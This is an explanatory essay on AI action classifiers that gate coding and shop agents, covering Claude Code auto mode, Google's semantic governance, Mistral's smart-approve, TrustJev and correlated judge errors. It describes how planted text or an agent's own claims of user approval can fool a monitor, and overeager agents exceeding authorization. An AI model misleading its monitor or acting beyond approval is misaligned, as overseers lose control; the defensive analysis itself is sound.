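A language model can judge whether a code change does what the developer asked, much as Kairos's judge decides on the effects that Kairos's rules leave open. In several products, a second model now labels each proposed action as safe or risky, and ordinary software applies a fixed rule to the label. Cline applies a similar rule to its requires_approval flag, but there the agent itself writes the flag.

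### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In March 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Code an auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions that the user would otherwise have to approve. Auto mode has since become the default for terminal sessions. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which decide most of the actions they match. It then lets the agent read files and edit those in its working folder, with a few exceptions. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, and if it returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

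Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own remarks or the tools' results. The agent's remarks are excluded because they could lead to a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the action. Tool results are excluded because planted text enters the conversation through them. Without those results, the classifier can't check whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up.

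In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's remarks and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses but also led it to block actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier is instructed to judge what an action would do, not how the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script. More than twenty default rules cover dangers such as destroying data, sending it outside or bypassing review. The classifier also has to determine what the user authorized. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize deleting a whole batch of them.

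The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons before answering. Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so the second stage can clear false alarms but can't catch anything the first missed.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
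|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorized. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for approval. The shop's agent has the same difficulty when it fills in customer_approved, because it too must decide whether a person's words amount to consent for a particular action.

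### Anthropic's later figures

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had answered 50 or more prompts refused only about 5% of the time. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, the gap is large, and it supports the suspicion that many people approve prompts without reading them.

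Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks that were harder to classify than ordinary use. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about the environment, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

In a separate test of prompt injection, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence about the classifier, because even without it, an average of only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which is less than one in 720. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex gave it full access and 5.83% of the time in Auto-review mode, although OpenAI has since updated that mode.

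### A different author and different evidence

If a second model classifies actions, the agent no longer labels its own. This helps if the agent made a mistake, or if planted text has misled the agent but never reaches the classifier. It helps much less if both models rely on the same false statement. Suppose the shop's agent writes "the customer has agreed to this refund", and the classifier reads that sentence and labels the refund safe. The only evidence for the label is still the agent's assertion.

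| What the judge reads | Different author for the label? | Different evidence behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's explanation | Yes | No |
| The planted document that misled the agent | Yes | No |
| The user's request and the bare tool call | Yes | Partly. The attacker can't edit the request, but both models could misread it. |
| The customer's recorded click | Yes | Yes |

*Gaming the Judge* (2026), one of several works relevant to the danger in the top row, found that an agent's written reasoning can mislead a model that evaluates its work, even when the agent's actions stay the same.

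Claude Code's classifier avoids the two weakest kinds of evidence, but it isn't fully independent of the agent. Anthropic notes that the classifier and the agent both read the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, so an error in that file could mislead both. Other facts now come from trusted software. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code itself checks for such work and gives the classifier the result. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. These checks serve the same purpose as the database lookups in the refund policy, although a model still interprets the results.

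### Google's and Mistral's versions

Google released a preview of its semantic governance policies in November 2026. Administrators write rules in plain English, and a language model judges each proposed tool call against those rules and the user's request. The call must pass both checks. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the judge also reads the list of tools and the chat history. If that history contains documents the agent has read, text planted in them can reach the judge.

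An example in Google Cloud's advice on writing rules shows how a judge can accept an approval without independent evidence. The rule forbids marketing campaigns without a manager's explicit approval. The user writes that a vice president has approved a budget of $50,000, and the agent proposes the campaign with that manager's email address in an approval field. The judge allows the call because the approval is "documented" in the conversation, although nobody has asked the manager. It would also allow the call if the user had invented the approval, whereas a rule that required an entry in the company's approval system would block that call.

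A Google engineer warns that verdicts under Google's semantic governance policies may vary because a language model judges each action, and recommends reviewing the verdicts in a trial mode first and keeping other controls in place (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*). The sample set-up in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* blocks actions if the judge model is unavailable.

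Mistral's coding agent, Vibe Code, has a similar mode called smart-approve. According to Mistral's *Safety, approvals, and permissions*, it always applies the user's permission rules first, then any approval the user has already given for the same call, and only then a model's judgement. The model bases its judgement on the user's request and the call's arguments, which is roughly what Anthropic's classifier reads. Vibe Code runs a call that the model has flagged as risky only if the user confirms it. If no small Mistral model is available, the agent's own model classifies the call in a separate run, and is likely to miss the same risks as the agent.

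### Limiting what the evidence can change

A judge often has to read untrusted text because the text contains the facts it needs. In *TrustJev*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to let such text supply facts without letting it change the policy. Their system is a decision model, which chooses from a fixed list of options instead of writing an answer. In their example, the policy allows service fee refunds of up to $5 and sends everything else to manual review. An email asking for $3 should change the decision to approval, but one asking for $200 should go to review even if it contains an instruction to skip the checks.

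TrustJev gives each option k a score

z_k = a_k + r_k, where |r_k| ≤ β

The policy score a_k depends only on the policy and the options. The correction r_k comes from the email, but it can't exceed the budget β, which the model also computes without reading the email.

Suppose the policy alone gives "review" a score of 10 and "approve" a score of 2, with a budget of 3. The worst possible email lowers "review" to 7 and raises "approve" to 5, so "review" still wins. With a budget of 5, the scores could become 5 and 7, and the email could reverse the decision. In general, if the policy's favourite leads by a margin m, no email can change the choice when

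m > 2β

This guarantee covers only decisions that the policy settles without facts from the evidence. In one test, it applied to all of those decisions and none of the others. In the refund example, the decision depends on the amount in the email, so the model must let the email change its answer. In such cases, the model's resistance to planted instructions comes from training and isn't guaranteed by a proof, but the model still decided about 99% of attacked cases correctly.

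Xu and colleagues compared a small version of TrustJev with 14 other methods on three sets of tasks. On a combined measure of accuracy with and without attacks, it beat the best rival by only 0.57 to 1.05 percentage points. Its lead was about two points when each case faced a single attack, and it grew with more attacks. When each case faced 32 different attacks, TrustJev answered all 32 correctly in 95.77% of cases, compared with 80.98% for the strongest rival. The attacks were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapts to the model's answers might succeed more often.

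The researchers also tested TrustJev on real companies' alerts with attacks added. It classified 97.65% of the attacked alerts correctly. A conventional program that extracted facts from the text and applied fixed rules classified 61.63% correctly, because the planted text also corrupted the extraction.

TrustJev separates instructions from factual claims, but it doesn't check whether the claims are true. If a customer writes that the refund is $3 but the refund tool will pay $200, the model correctly applies the policy to the wrong amount. The shop would still have to read the amount from the tool call.

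### What a second classifier adds

If one classifier misses some harmful actions, the shop could add another and run only those actions that both label safe. Suppose each misses 10% of harmful refunds. If their errors are independent, both miss 1%. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

with p = 0.1. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such correlations among models that judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, which gives

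0.01 + 0.42 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 4.8%

| Pair of classifiers | Error correlation | Missed by both, per 1,000 harmful refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 10 |
| A leading model and a small open-weight model | 0.07 | 16 |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 48 |
| Identical errors | 1 | 100 |

The second classifier still cuts misses from 100 to 48, but it would cut them to 10 if the two classifiers' errors were independent. These figures only illustrate the effect, since comparing answers is a different task from classifying tool calls. The open-weight models were also much less accurate, so a real open-weight classifier would probably miss more than 10%. Letting either classifier block a refund also makes false alarms more likely.

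Using a second model from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between models from one company (0.40) as between models from different companies. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, and also among more accurate models. Using a different type of model doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that the errors of decision models such as Jev, a commercial forerunner of TrustJev, correlate with those of ordinary language models.

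Two classifiers that read the same false statement could both fail, even if different developers built them, just as two policy engines that read the same field could. Giving one classifier the record of the customer's click would probably reduce this risk more than replacing its model.

### Leaving only the open cases to the model

The main objection to all these designs is that they make a supposedly deterministic check probabilistic. The label may be wrong or change from one run to the next. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) therefore distrusts AI-based protection against prompt injection and prefers a sandbox that deterministically restricts file access and network connections.

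Defenders reply that fixed rules can't express whether an action fits the user's purpose. A command that overwrites a project's history looks the same whether the user asked for it or the agent decided to run it on its own. The user's message shows which it was, but the message is free text, so a person or a model has to interpret it. Sapien's generator does this before the agent starts.

A policy engine is better suited to some rules, and a second model to others. One of Google's sample rules forbids automated refunds above $75. A policy engine can check that amount exactly, so a language model would only add cost and a chance of error. But the engine can't determine from the numbers in the call whether "sort out my order" was a request for a refund.

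Claude Code and Vibe Code both combine the two methods by letting fixed rules decide first. For the shop, the order could be:

```
DENY if a fixed prohibition matches
otherwise ALLOW if a fixed permission matches
otherwise ask the classifier:
    "safe"               -> ALLOW
    "risky" or no answer -> ASK A PERSON
```

If planted text completely fools the classifier, the classifier can approve every call that the rules leave open, but none that they prohibit. Suppose the shop's rules forbid any refund above 500 and any monthly total above 1,000 per customer, and permit confirmed refunds up to 100. The classifier then decides only on the remaining refunds. At worst it approves all of them, and each customer still can't receive more than 1,000 a month. The shop can decide in advance whether it could afford that loss.

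The prohibitions must be in code for this to work. Claude Code's classifier has "hard deny" rules that no user request can override, but they are written in plain English, and a model has to recognize when they apply. A user can also state a limit in the conversation, such as "don't push", but the classifier may lose it when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule, which applies before the call reaches the classifier.

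Fixed permissions need the same care because they let calls skip the classifier. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends the broadest ones, such as permission to run any shell command. Narrower ones stay in force and may allow a command with a destructive argument that the user did not foresee. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier instead, which delays each one.
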